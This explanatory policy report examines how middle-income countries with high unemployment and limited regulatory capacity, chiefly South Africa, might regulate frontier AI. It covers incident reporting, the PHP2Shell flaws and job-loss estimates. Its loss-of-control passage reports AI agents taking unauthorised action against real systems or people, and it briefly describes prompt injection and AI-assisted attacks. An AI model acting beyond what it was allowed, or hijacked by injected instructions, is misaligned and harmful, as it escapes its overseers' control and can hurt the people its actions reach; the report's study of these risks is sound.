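# Regulating frontier AI in middle-income countries with high unemployment and limited regulatory capacity

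## What frontier AI, high unemployment and limited regulatory capacity mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, but people all over the world use them and can be harmed by them. Other governments have to decide how to regulate a technology whose makers are largely out of their reach. This is especially hard in middle-income countries where millions of people have no work and the state employs few officials who can oversee AI. Weak rules leave citizens open to fraud and unfair automated decisions, while heavy rules may drive away badly needed investment or go unenforced. South Africa is a middle-income country with very high unemployment and few trained AI regulators.

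### Frontier models and computing thresholds

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as translating, programming and answering questions, and other companies can build it into their own products. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the term as a legal concept to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act describes a model trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", which means that the model learns by predicting missing pieces of the data, so people don't need to label it first. The model must also perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The definition applies however the company puts the model on the market, whether as a free download or a paid service.

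Frontier models are the most advanced members of this class. Lawmakers usually identify them by the computing power used in training, because this test does not depend on opinion. The measure is the total number of elementary calculations, called floating-point operations, which outsiders can often estimate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm from a model's capabilities or reach. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

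Neither number measures danger. The European test concerns a model's capability and uses the operation count as a proxy, but better training methods can give a smaller model abilities that once required a larger one. The count is attractive to a small regulator because it doesn't require a laboratory. Schwab and colleagues relied on published outside estimates when they judged that Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada fall below the Californian threshold. However, few of the countries they studied have put any such definition into force. Three-quarters of the binding instruments in their sample never define general-purpose AI, and most of the definitions they found are in guidance and strategy papers.

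### Duties on a model and duties on a system

The company that trains a model is its developer, which EU law calls the provider of the model. A company or public body that uses an AI system in its own work is a deployer. If a bank in Johannesburg buys software that ranks job applicants using a model trained by a Californian company, the bank is the deployer and the Californian company is the developer. A third firm may have written the recruitment software.

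A law can place duties on the system or on the model. For the system, it might require the bank to check whether the rankings disadvantage women, tell applicants that software scored them, and let a person review a rejection. A South African authority can inspect the bank to see whether it complies. For the model, a law might require the developer to test, before release, whether the model gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon, which nobody at the bank could do.

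Schwab and colleagues argue that obligations at one end of the AI supply chain cannot simply replace obligations at the other. Training fixes a model's capabilities, and every product built on the model inherits them. Because one model serves many purposes, inspecting a single product will not reveal most of what the model can do. In their example, the developer's choice of training data and its safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children, but a user may produce them in any country where the model is available.

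### What counts as middle-income

The World Bank groups economies by gross national income per person, which is the income a country's residents earn at home and abroad divided by the population. The Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that it converts this figure to dollars by a method that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates, and that it revises the groups every July 1. *World Bank Income Classification, 2026* (2026), a study page by Shankar IAS Parliament for Indian civil-service candidates, gives the cut-offs for the year to June 2027. Low-income economies have $1,175 or less per person, and lower-middle-income economies have $1,176 to $4,635. The upper-middle band begins just above that, and its ceiling a year earlier was $13,935, according to the World Bank. If the ceiling rose in step with the other cut-offs, it would now be roughly $14,400.

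South Africa, Botswana and Brazil are in the upper-middle-income band, and Kenya, Nigeria, Tunisia and India are in the lower-middle one. Namibia dropped into the lower-middle band in 2025 (Voronoi, 2025). Jordan moved up to the upper-middle band in July 2026, largely because its statisticians revised the national accounts and raised their estimate of the economy's size by almost 10%. The reclassification itself did not create jobs or improve the country's capacity to regulate. Income bands affect which countries can borrow on easy terms, but they are a poor guide to how well a state can supervise AI.

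### How statisticians count people without work

The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, and the strict unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without work. South Africa generally counts people as unemployed only if they did no work in the survey week, looked for work in the previous four weeks and are free to start. Anyone who worked even one hour that week counts as employed. SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026) reports that 8.6 million South Africans were unemployed and 16.8 million had work in the third quarter of 2026, a strict rate of 33.7%.

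This calculation leaves out people who want a job but have given up searching. South Africa used to publish an "expanded" rate that included them. Stats SA's *Beyond the Unemployment Rate* describes LU3, the measure that replaced it in the third quarter of 2025. LU3 also counts people who are available for work but have other reasons for not searching, and people who are searching but cannot start yet. The change made little difference to the rate, which for the second quarter of 2025 was 42.9% under the old measure and 43.0% under LU3.

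In late 2026, South Africa's potential labour force, the extra group counted in the wider unemployment rate (LU3), included 4.6 million people, 3.7 million of them discouraged job-seekers. Adding the 4.6 million to both the unemployed and the labour force gives 13.2 million people out of 30 million, or 44.0%. In the third quarter of 2025, Stats SA put LU3 at 46.9% for women and 38.3% for men. The gap by schooling is even larger. In the second quarter of 2026, the strict rate, which excludes the potential labour force, was 12.4% for graduates and 39.2% for people who had not finished secondary school.

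The youth unemployment rate leaves out students and others who are not looking for work. The NEET rate is the share of all young people, including students, who are not in employment, education or training. Because it is measured against this larger group, a country's NEET rate can be well below its youth unemployment rate without meaning that young people are doing any better.

| Measure | South Africa, Q3 2026 | Botswana, 2024/25 | Namibia, 2023 |
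|---|---|---|---|
| Strict unemployment rate | 33.7% | 21.0% | 36.9% |
| Rate including people who want work but are not searching | 44.0% | 27.3% | – |
| Youth unemployment rate | 47.3% (ages 15–34) | 28.9% (ages 15–35) | 44.4% (ages 15–34) |
| Youth not in work or study | 36.4% (ages 15–24, Q2 2026) | 37.1% | – |
| Share of working-age people with work | about 40% | 51.4% | 29.1% |

The Botswana column comes from Statistics Botswana's *Botswana Multi Topic Household Survey 2024/25 Labour Force Preliminary Stats Brief*. For the strict rate, that survey counts only people who looked for work in the past seven days, against four weeks in South Africa, which lowers the strict rate. Whether unemployment has risen or fallen depends on which rate is used. Between 2015/16 and 2024/25 the strict rate rose from 17.6% to 21.0%, while the extended rate fell by five or six points. (The brief gives the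 earlier extended rate as both 32.5% and 33.5%.) A separate quarterly survey, which Statistics Botswana still displays on its website, put unemployment at 27.6% in early 2024. Because the two surveys differ, the gap between 27.6% and 21.0% is not evidence of a sudden recovery.

A smaller share of working-age people have work in Namibia than in South Africa, although the two countries' strict unemployment rates look similar. Xinhua's *Namibia's jobless rate at 36.9 pct in 2023* (2025) reported that only 867,247 of Namibia's 1,876,122 working-age people were in the labour force, and 546,805, or 29.1% of the working-age population, had work. Namibia's working-age population includes people over 64 and South Africa's does not, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Like the strict rate, the youth rate of 44.4%, which allAfrica cites from the 2023 survey, leaves out people who have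 stopped looking for work.

The most recent official figures for Jordan and Tunisia are older and are best treated as approximate. Unemployment among Jordanian citizens was a little over 21% in 2024, and Tunisia's rate was between 15% and 16% during 2025. As in the southern African countries, the strict unemployment rate is high in both, even without counting people who have given up looking for work.

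### Why a low rate can hide a shortage of work

Official unemployment is low in Kenya and Nigeria under the strict definition, at about 5% in Kenya at the end of 2022 and 4.3% in Nigeria in the second quarter of 2024. These rates depend heavily on the definition used. Nigeria's statistics bureau used to class anyone who worked fewer than 20 hours a week as unemployed, and it reported a rate of 33.3% for the last quarter of 2020. It later adopted the international rule, which counts anyone who works at least one hour a week as employed. The published rate then fell to around 5%, mostly because of the change in counting.

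The one-hour rule, which counts anyone who worked at least an hour in the survey week as employed, suits countries where people who lose a job can live on benefits while they look for another. Elsewhere, people without savings have to earn something at once, so they sell phone credit, carry loads or help on a relative's stall. Statisticians call this work informal when the business is unregistered or the worker has no entitlements such as paid leave or a pension. In mid-2024 about 93% of employed Nigerians worked informally. In Kenya the informal sector supplies more than four-fifths of jobs outside small-scale farming. South Africa's informal sector is unusually small, with about a fifth of employed people, so more of the country's shortage of work shows up as open unemployment.

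Informal work can also hide job losses in a country with a high official unemployment rate. The labour economist Abel Mapango told Business Weekly (2026) that many people pushed out of jobs in Botswana had moved into casual work or informal survival activities and so were not counted as unemployed. Similarly, if software replaces a call-centre agent in Nairobi who then sells vegetables by the road, Kenya's unemployment rate does not change. To detect such losses, governments also need figures on hours, earnings and informal work.

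Brazil and India are useful comparisons for their law rather than their unemployment. Brazil's unemployment rate was below 6% in late 2025, which is low for the country. India has a great deal of informal work, but it is included here as an example of how a large lower-middle-income state writes rules for AI.

### The parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is what a state has available to make and enforce rules, which here means staff, money, skills, powers and independence. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) uses a broader notion of AI governance capacity that also includes data centres, research, private investment and the population's skills. The gaps in this broader capacity are vast, with about 260 data centres in all of Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States, according to the paper. The narrower list is more helpful for designing rules, because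 a regulator can do useful work without a data centre nearby.

A regulator needs enough staff to read reports, answer complaints and visit companies. It needs money to pay their salaries, hire outside experts and fund a court case against an opponent with far more lawyers. The staff also need relevant skills, since ten good inspectors of bank branches may be unable to judge whether a developer's safety test was any good. The regulator needs legal powers to demand documents, enter premises, impose fines and order a product off the market. It also needs enough independence to use those powers against a ministry, or against a company the president has welcomed as an investor.

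Strength in one part of regulatory capacity rarely makes up for weakness in another. An agency that can demand a developer's test results but has nobody able to interpret them collects documents it can't use. The reverse also happens. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every AI evaluation body in their sample without any power to act on its findings. A country can borrow skills by using a foreign institute's technical report, but only its own parliament can grant a regulator powers at home.

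### Governing companies that a state cannot license

Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen countries and the European Union, which they call AI middle powers because none hosts a frontier developer. The group includes rich countries such as Germany and Singapore, as well as South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and India. Each must govern models made by companies "it cannot license or tax". South Africa's parliament could pass a law requiring a licence, but if the developer has no office, staff or property in the country, the authorities have little to inspect and nothing to seize. They can then only threaten to block the service, which would also hurt the local firms and workers who depend on it.

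Existing duties tend to fall on those whom regulators can reach: deployers, online platforms, public purchasers, and firms that a financial or health regulator already supervises. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

Opinions differ on whether that is a failure or good sense. Schwab and colleagues set out the case of the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks that attempts by middle powers to constrain frontier development were always marginal and now do harm. In his view, these states bear the disruption from AI but get few of its gains, and would do better to govern how AI is used at home. Schwab and colleagues reply that a country can close many of its gaps without waiting for an international agreement, and that some of those gaps concern the models themselves.

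The dispute is partly about whether strict rules elsewhere protect people in countries that have none. One argument in the literature is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give the full risk documentation only to European customers, since a second set of paperwork costs little. The opposing argument is that Europe's safety measures for the most powerful models apply to the model itself, and building a separate version for each market would be expensive, so a safeguard added for Europe would also reach Namibia. If the second argument is right, Namibian users get some protection from a law that Namibia had no part in writing. Even then, the Namibian regulator may never see the documents that show what the developer tested.

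## Deciding which harms to act on and preparing for incidents

AI can help criminals break into computers, let a fraudster imitate a relative's voice, or cut a family off from benefits by mistake. A small regulator can't work on every harm, so it has to decide where its staff will make a difference. Severity alone is a poor guide, because some of the gravest harms depend on choices that a developer makes abroad before release, while many smaller ones happen in banks and ministries that local officials can inspect.

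### Sorting harms by what the state can stop

For each harm, officials can ask how likely and how severe it is in their country, at what point someone could stop it, and whether the state can act at that point. Likelihood and severity depend on local conditions. Voice-cloning fraud matters more where people send most of their money by phone, and an attack on a hospital does more damage where the hospital has no backup systems.

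Developers and governments can act to prevent or limit harm at four points. During training, the developer can keep dangerous material out of the data and teach the model to refuse certain requests. Before release, it can test the model and withhold it. While people use the model, the law can restrict what a bank, a ministry or a political campaign does with it. After harm occurs, the authorities can limit the damage and help the victims.

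In countries without a frontier developer, most bans apply to how AI is used. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 concern a model's capability, and 13 concern an outcome. A developer can test for a capability before release, but the authorities can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it and somebody has noticed. More than half of the prohibitions do not specify who should detect violations.

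For seven commonly discussed harms, the answers come out roughly as follows.

| Harm | Best point to stop it | What a state without a frontier developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Release, use and aftermath | Warn operators, install fixes quickly, disconnect unsafe systems |
| Fraud and voice cloning | Use and aftermath | Make banks delay, trace and reverse suspicious payments |
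| Election deepfakes | Use | Penalise campaigns and order platforms to remove material |
| Biological misuse | Training and release | Watch for outbreaks and control dangerous laboratory supplies |
| Loss of control | Training and release | Limit what AI agents may do in public systems |
| Abuse by the government | Use | Give courts and independent bodies access to the system |
| Faulty welfare or credit decisions | Use | Audit the system and let people appeal |

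In a voice-cloning fraud, a criminal copies someone's voice from a recording and phones that person's mother or employer to ask for money. Rules for commercial voice products won't stop criminals who run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. But the stolen money usually has to pass through a bank or mobile-money company that the state already licenses. Israel makes use of this oversight. According to Schwab and colleagues, its anti-money-laundering authority tells financial firms to file a report when they suspect a customer of using generative AI or a deepfake.

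Brazil has binding rules on election deepfakes, although its general AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. Before the 2024 municipal elections, the Superior Electoral Court, which runs the country's elections and judges disputes about them, adopted Resolution 23.732. The resolution bans synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the person consented, and it covers dead and fictional people. Campaigns may use other AI-made content if they label it clearly and name the technology, with exceptions for routine edits such as improving picture quality. They may not use a chatbot to simulate a conversation with the candidate. A candidate who breaks the deepfake ban can lose the right to stand or, if elected, lose the seat. Platforms share liability if they fail to remove such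 material immediately during the campaign.

These penalties work against candidates, who have a seat to lose. The court depends on the platforms to act against an anonymous account abroad, and a fake recording released the night before a vote may change minds before any judge hears it. A country that copies the rules also needs an electoral body independent of the government. Otherwise the ruling party could have a genuine recording of its own misconduct taken down as a fake.

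Biological misuse could kill far more people than any of these frauds, but a middle-income state has little influence over it. Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition across all twenty jurisdictions that covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons capabilities. A similar ban in Botswana wouldn't change the capabilities of a model trained in California. Better disease surveillance would help, and it would be worth the money even without an attack because it also detects natural outbreaks.

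Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and resists correction. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. The developer has to correct such behaviour in the model, but a finance ministry that lets an agent pay suppliers can cap the payments, keep a log and make sure a named official can disconnect the agent.

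When the government itself abuses AI, the state has to enforce the law against itself. Buenos Aires had a facial recognition system that it could legally use only to look for listed fugitives. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) recounts how two civil-society organisations challenged the system in court. Technical examinations ordered by the court in 2022 found searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. The citizens' right to sue and the judges' power to order an inspection mattered more than an AI regulator would have, because a regulator that answered to the same government might never have looked.

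### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The clearest recent example of AI changing the threat to ordinary computer systems involves PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released urgent fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws to how PHP handled running out of memory. If a request reached the memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

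A PHP developer noticed the first signs of a security flaw in 2024 while fixing a problem found in an outside audit. Nobody then knew how to exploit the flaw, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other software. The small security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits AI with part of Calif's success.

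The maintainers then spent ten weeks preparing fixes and sharing them confidentially with the largest web hosts. On October 20, two days before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers leaked online. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. That may be right, but the attackers weren't far behind. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out.

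On the day of the release, many operators began by working out whether they ran PHP. *Cran warns about PHP vulnerability* (van der Walt, 2026) reported on October 23, two days after the release, that Namibia's communications regulator and national cyber emergency team had issued a public notice warning of the flaws. The same day, South Africa's Presidency announced that its website was temporarily unavailable because of a "global cybersecurity event", according to *SA's Presidency website taken down as cybersecurity flaw sparks warnings* (Dolley, 2026). *PHP flaw threatens 92% of Namibian websites* (van der Walt, 2026) reported on October 28 that Namibia hosts about 1,425 websites and that the flaws may have left as many as 1,310 of them open to attack. This does not mean that anyone broke into those sites.

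TechCentral's *PHP flaws trigger global scramble as hackers pounce* (2026) reported that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw millions of attempted attacks. The feared wave of mass break-ins did not follow. Whittaker attributes this to the head start for large hosts and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reported that some attackers reached password data and login secrets at a European government body, with signs that they had used AI agents. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) described 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries.

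By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins can't settle the question, because the rush to install the fixes may have kept it small.

### Frontier risk or the systems already in use

Some writers on AI safety argue that dangerous frontier models will harm countries with weak institutions first. A developer might judge a model safe to release because rich countries have skilled security teams, good hospitals and officials who can phone the developer's staff. The same model would also reach countries that have none of these, where engineers would take longer to restore a power grid after an attack. Schwab and colleagues similarly argue that the countries least equipped to detect AI failures are also the least able to absorb them.

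The PHP case supports part of this argument. A single flaw exposed most of Namibia's websites, and the maintainers gave early fixes to the companies with the most server space, so a ministry running its own server in Windhoek was unlikely to get one early. But the break-ins reported in the press were at a European government body and a network linked to the US government. Skilled attackers seem to have gone for valuable targets first. Poorer countries may also have suffered intrusions that nobody detected, so the evidence is weak both for and against the claim that they are the "first victims".

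Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that attention to frontier risk leaves today's harms unexamined. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, where they help decide matters such as welfare, health care and policing. Yet Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia combined. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa. They argue that the new AI safety institutes will not fill the gap because their mandates cover the capabilities of frontier models but not systems already in use.

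Their strongest evidence is an audit of a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for risk so that local offices can decide whom to help. The institutions that commissioned the audit received it in March 2020 and never published it. The system's reported score for how well it ranks children by risk was 0.94 out of 1. Only about 3 children in 1,000 experience the event it predicts, so a model can score well on that measure mostly by recognising the many children who were never in danger. At the threshold that triggers an alert, the system caught 73% of cases. If those rates held for all 3.9 million children, it would miss about 3,200 of some 11,700 cases.

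The system also predicted the wrong event, which was a child's entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family. The developers chose this event because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, and the system tends to miss them. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its training data included nobody of that age.

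AI tools in health care can also fail without anyone noticing. An audit of Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse, found that it underestimated the risk most often for younger women. Unlike the child-welfare report, the audit is public, and its recommendations included warning staff about the error.

This evidence also has limits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, which carried out both audits, and Galdon Clavell heads an international association of algorithmic auditors, so they have an interest in more auditing. The child-welfare and hospital tools are also prediction models built for one task, so we can learn little from them about general-purpose models. But the two kinds of system are becoming harder to distinguish. Eticas also assessed a platform that uses a generative model to advise farmers in Kenya and India. The platform's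 team had checked its answers carefully but had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to hijack the model, and no plan for AI incidents.

A small state can't decide how to spend its money from either argument alone. Even if dangerous frontier models would hurt Namibia most, Namibia can't stop their release, so it should press developers and foreign governments on releases and spend its own money on defences. But a welfare ministry can order an audit of its own software this year. Faulty decisions, fraud and cyberattacks should therefore be the top domestic priorities. Preparing for a biological attack or a loss of control should get a smaller share of the money, spent mainly on measures that also help in other emergencies. Job loss differs from these harms because it can happen even when AI works as intended.

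### Designing an incident reporting system

A government can't set priorities well if it learns of AI failures only from newspapers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, listed 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but nobody knows how many went unrecorded. Schwab and colleagues break an enforceable reporting duty into four parts: a body that receives the report, a trigger, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. South Africa has no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI, so it could design all four together.

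The first step is to name one office to receive all incident reports and pass each to the right authority. A hospital whose AI system has failed shouldn't have to work out whether to report it to the health department, the privacy regulator or the police. The office can also notice when the same model fails in several places, a task that no country in Schwab and colleagues' sample assigns to anyone.

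The office has to be accessible to ordinary people as well as companies. In *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, Albayaydh and Flechais (2026) compared official scores of national cybersecurity capacity with research in Jordanian homes. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, yet a domestic worker filmed by a smart camera may not know of any authority that would take her complaint. Official scores can credit a country for running an awareness campaign without measuring how many people it reached. A South African reporting point would therefore need a free phone line and staff who speak the main languages. It should also let a union or a neighbour report on behalf of someone who fears losing their job.

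The duty to report an incident should be triggered by the harm itself, such as death, serious injury, loss of essential income or disruption of a vital service. Existing channels, such as the duty to report data breaches, are convenient because the regulator already has the powers and firms know the form, but their triggers miss new harms. If software wrongly stopped the pensions of 5,000 people, nobody would have to report it as long as no data had leaked, no service had gone down and no payment looked suspicious. A small amendment to existing rules can help. In India, the cyber emergency team, CERT-In, lists AI-assisted attacks among the events that firms must report within six hours.

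Deadlines for reporting incidents should depend on severity. The EU's AI Act generally allows up to 15 days to report an incident involving a high-risk system, ten if someone has died, and two if critical infrastructure has failed. A Brazilian rule gives courts 72 hours to report harmful events involving generative AI. A country like South Africa could combine these precedents into a simple scale.

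| Level | Example | First report due | Who joins the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Attackers take over a hospital or payment system | 6 hours | Cyber emergency team; bank supervisor if money is at risk |
| Serious | Software wrongly stops thousands of benefit payments | 72 hours | The ministry responsible and the privacy regulator |
| Limited | A lender's model wrongly rejects a small group of applicants | 15 days | The credit regulator |
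| Near miss | Staff catch an AI agent before it pays a false invoice | Quarterly summary | Reporting point only |

A first report can be limited to what happened, who is affected and which AI system was involved. If the form requires a full explanation within six hours, staff will spend that time writing it instead of repairing the damage. Near misses belong on the scale because they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. No country that Schwab and colleagues studied requires near misses to be reported, but under voluntary guidance in South Korea, financial companies should report when they fear an AI incident may occur.

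India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database that carries no threat of penalty, because firms that expect a fine may hide their mistakes. But the worst offenders will report least if reporting is purely voluntary. A reasonable compromise is to fine firms for concealing a serious incident and to count prompt reporting in their favour when setting any penalty for the incident itself.

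The reporting point also needs working links with the cyber emergency team and the banks before an incident. In a voice-cloning fraud the money may be gone within the hour, so the office needs a contact at every large bank and mobile-money company who can freeze a transfer, even at night. Banks should report the method used in a fraud, such as a fake call from a chief executive, so that the office can warn the others. A financial supervisor can often ask for this through guidance, because the firms it licenses already expect it to check on them.

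### A plan for urgent patches

In October 2026, much of the delay in installing security fixes was administrative. Every public body therefore needs an up-to-date list of its software, with the version of each program and the name of the person or contractor who can update it. The list should mark the systems that people depend on most, such as those that pay social grants.

Someone must also have the authority to switch a system off. As the PHP fixes came out, the EU's cyber emergency team advised taking sites offline if they couldn't install them, according to TechCentral's *Critical PHP vulnerabilities put a large part of the web at risk* (2026). That is an easy decision for a ministry's news page, but shutting down a grants portal could leave families without money. The agency therefore needs another way to pay them and should agree in advance how long the system may stay down.

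After patching, staff have to confirm that the fix is in place and look for earlier intruders, because a patch doesn't remove them and at least one attacker was trying the PHP flaws before the fixes existed. If there are signs of a break-in, the agency should change its passwords and login keys. It will also have to repeat this process as more flaws are found. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws on November 19, one of which remained because an October repair had been incomplete.

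### Who gets early defensive access

AI can find and repair software flaws as well as exploit them, so it matters which defenders get the strongest models first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but how much it helped in finding them in practice was unclear.

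The PHP Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026 and later joined an OpenAI programme under which Calif audited PHP. Countries outside these programmes benefited too, because a fix to PHP protects a Namibian website as soon as its operator installs it. But the companies running the programmes have little reason to examine software that only one country uses, such as the code that pays South Africa's social grants or runs a Kenyan county's hospital records.

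Middle-income governments could ask developers for supervised access to check a few such systems, either through their cyber emergency team or through a trusted regional partner. They would need staff to handle the results. Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed flaws but also had to check over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated an earlier report or described a problem nobody could reproduce. A national team of five would do better to start with one vital system than to scan everything the government owns.

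Governments can also ask for earlier warning of flaws in shared software. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and the PHP details leaked even from a restricted group, but a warning can be useful without revealing much. The maintainers could tell national cyber teams to keep staff on call on a certain date for an urgent update to common web software, without naming the product. With that notice, Namibia's team could have updated its list of government websites and contacted their operators before October 21.

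## Estimating the effect on jobs where unemployment is high

Before a government writes rules for AI at work, it needs a rough idea of how many jobs AI could remove. Nobody can forecast the number precisely, but an official with a labour force survey and a spreadsheet can work out whether it is likely to be in the tens or hundreds of thousands, and which assumption affects the estimate most.

### The parts of the estimate

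The estimate starts with the number of people in work. The official multiplies it by the share of jobs that are exposed, meaning that AI could do or help with many of their tasks. The next factor is the share of exposed work that AI could take over completely, and the one after that is the share of employers who actually use it that way. The result is the number of jobs displaced. Some jobs also appear because AI makes a service cheaper or creates demand for something new, and these come off the total:

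*Net jobs lost = (employment × share exposed × share automated × adoption) − jobs created*

The number of jobs AI will create is the hardest part to estimate. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which customer support staff with an AI assistant did 15% more work. At that rate, a call centre with 100 agents would need only 87 to answer the same calls. If it cut its prices and clients sent 15% more calls, all 100 agents would keep their jobs, and any growth beyond that would mean hiring. Lower prices might well lead a small clinic to pay for a telephone service for the first time, but a bank would not receive more complaints because answering them had become cheaper.

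### How many jobs are exposed

The newest exposure figures rest on an index that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, built with Poland's National Research Institute. As *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) explains, the index scores how feasible it is for generative AI to do each of nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's national list of occupations. The scores draw on a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and AI modelling. Each occupation has an average score and a measure of how much the scores of its tasks vary.

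The second measure helps distinguish jobs that AI could replace from jobs it could assist with. Many clerical jobs score high on almost every task, so AI could take over most of the work. An office manager or a psychologist has some tasks that AI could do and others that still need a person, so AI is more likely to change the job than to eliminate it.

*Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) estimates that about a quarter of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3% are in the highest exposure category. The share in that category is higher for women (4.7%) than for men (2.4%), largely because women hold more clerical posts (UN News, 2025).

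The share of jobs exposed to AI rises with national income. In the ILO's 2025 model, it was 34% in high-income countries, 25% in upper-middle-income countries, 20% in lower-middle-income countries and 11% in low-income countries. Gmyrek and colleagues used detailed surveys from more countries and found a narrower range, from about 32% in rich countries to 15% in the poorest.

The World Bank separates the jobs that AI might replace from those it might improve. Generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in developing countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. The shares that it could make more productive are much closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). (The foreword to the Bank's main report uses looser figures, "less than a tenth" and "more than a third", for the jobs open to automation, so quotations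 from it can seem to conflict.)

The International Monetary Fund's best-known figures, from 2024, are older and much higher. Its economists estimated that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. They used a different index, which covers AI in general and more readily counts an occupation as exposed. The ILO and World Bank figures are close partly because both draw on the ILO index, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

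### Why less exposure can also mean smaller gains

Poorer countries show less exposure mainly because fewer of their people work in offices. Ethiopia, for example, has few insurance clerks and many farmers, whose physical work a chatbot can't do. People with the same job title also do different work in different countries. Gmyrek and colleagues compared skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in poorer ones do less analysis and more manual and routine work, even in occupations with high exposure scores. When they adjusted for this, countries such as Ghana and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking. The standard figures therefore probably overstate both the threat and the benefit there.

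Poor infrastructure also delays the gains from AI much more than the losses. People without internet access hold about 67 million of the 442 million jobs in the sample that AI could improve. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. But the office workers whom AI could replace usually have a connection already. Even in low-income countries, 72% of graduates in jobs open to automation are online.

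South Africa has better internet access than Guinea-Bissau, so its workers can use AI more easily but are also less protected from losing their jobs to it. Gmyrek and colleagues found high internet access among the workers most at risk in upper-middle-income countries generally.

AI use is still much lower outside rich countries. By April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income and 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones.

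### A worked estimate for South Africa

The calculation below starts from South Africa's employment figure for the third quarter of 2026. Gmyrek and colleagues' sample does not include South Africa, so the calculation uses the ILO's average share of exposed jobs in upper-middle-income countries, 25%.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People in work | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Share of jobs exposed | 25% | 25% |
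| Share of exposed work automated | 18% | 32% |
| Adoption | 10% | 50% |
| Jobs displaced | 76,000 | 672,000 |
| Jobs created | 38,000 | 168,000 |
| Net jobs lost | 38,000 | 504,000 |
| Strict unemployment rate (now 33.7%) | 33.8% | 35.7% |

The low figure for automation is 18% of exposed work, or 4.5% of all jobs, which is the World Bank's average for developing countries. The high figure is 8% of all jobs, midway between the shares of women (10%) and men (6%) who face automation risk in upper-middle-income countries.

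The low adoption figure is roughly today's level. In World Bank surveys of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, an average of 10% used AI agents, automated whole processes with AI or made similarly advanced use of it. The high figure of 50% is a guess for the mid-2030s. The number of jobs created is also a guess, equal to half the number displaced in the low case and a quarter in the high case.

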